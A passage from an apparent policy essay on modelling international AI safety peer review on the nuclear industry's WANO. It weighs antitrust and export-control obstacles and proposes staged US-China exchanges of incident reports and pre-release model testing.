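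| Regional centres | Similar plants, with reviewers from other regions | Leading companies are concentrated in two rival countries | Needs changes |
| Pressure among chief executives | A small group with little to gain from a colleague's failure | The group is small, but its members are rivals | Needs changes |
| Insurance | Members pay for one another's losses | No mutual insurer, and little cover for catastrophes | Fails without a law |
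| A regulator | It can inspect plants and close them | Governments have some power, but the standards are unclear or narrow | Needs changes |

### What antitrust and export law might forbid

Competition law would affect some of these features more than others. Competitors generally may not agree to fix prices or restrict supply. A warning about a misconfigured test does neither, but a review that made a company postpone a release would be much riskier legally, because customers would have to wait for the product and the reviewers' employers might gain from the delay.

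Reviewers should therefore report their findings but have no vote on the launch date. The association could also bar discussion of prices, customers and product plans at its meetings and have an independent lawyer attend. Trout lists antitrust law among the obstacles to cooperation and argues that an insurance mandate could give developers legal protection when they work together on safety. A narrower law covering incident reports and safety reviews might be easier to pass.

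Export law could be a bigger obstacle because it may apply to conversations, as the Part 810 rule on nuclear technology can. It is unclear how American officials would treat an engineer who explained to a Chinese developer how to prevent a model from misusing its tools. Sharing a general lesson about supervision would probably cause little legal trouble, but sharing working code or details of an unreleased model might cause more.

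The Energy Department's guidance on Part 810 mentions WANO visits. The Commerce Department could similarly publish a list for AI of the subjects that companies may discuss freely and those that need permission, so that companies don't have to guess. It could also set a short deadline for answering requests for permission.

### One American company and one Chinese company

WANO's Chinese and American members benefit because many other countries also run reactors. The team that reviewed Tianwan 4 came from seven countries, so the review didn't depend on trust between China and the United States alone. Most leading AI developers come from one of those two countries, and few people elsewhere have the experience to lead a review team or settle a dispute about a finding.

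Some kinds of safety information are also harder to share than others. Hatz describes research by Ding on American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing the more complex safety technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. American and Chinese AI developers should therefore be able to exchange warnings about testing mistakes long before they could send each other inspection teams.

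The invented report about the misconfigured test would need few changes for a Chinese reader. Its author might wait to share it until the contractor had repaired the test environment, in case someone used the report to attack that environment. The author could also remove the contractor's name if no Chinese company was a customer. A Chinese developer would still learn from the report to check who was responsible for isolating its tests.

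The two sides could next try a limited review of a model. A Chinese developer that plans to publish its weights could let a foreign team test them a few weeks before release. The developer would give away little, since anyone could soon download the model, and it could still correct a serious problem. In return, an American developer that keeps its weights secret could offer early access through its own servers. The exchange would be unequal, because the American company would reveal less. Each side should send its findings to the other privately and test the corrected model afterwards.

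Chinese developers would also need to help write the criteria from the start. Hatz recounts a lesson that Boudreaux and colleagues drew from the Baruch Plan, an American proposal after the Second World War to put nuclear technology under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Chinese companies could see an AI association the same way if its criteria came only from American safety frameworks. They would be even more suspicious if its American members also used it to catch Chinese companies copying their models, as members of the Frontier Model Forum reportedly use that body. Detecting copying should stay in a separate organisation.

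On-site visits between American and Chinese developers would not work for now. A reviewer's government might want to know everything he had seen, and he might not be free to refuse. At most, a short visit by reviewers from third countries looks feasible. It would cover only how the company sets up tests and handles incidents, with no access to model weights or training methods.
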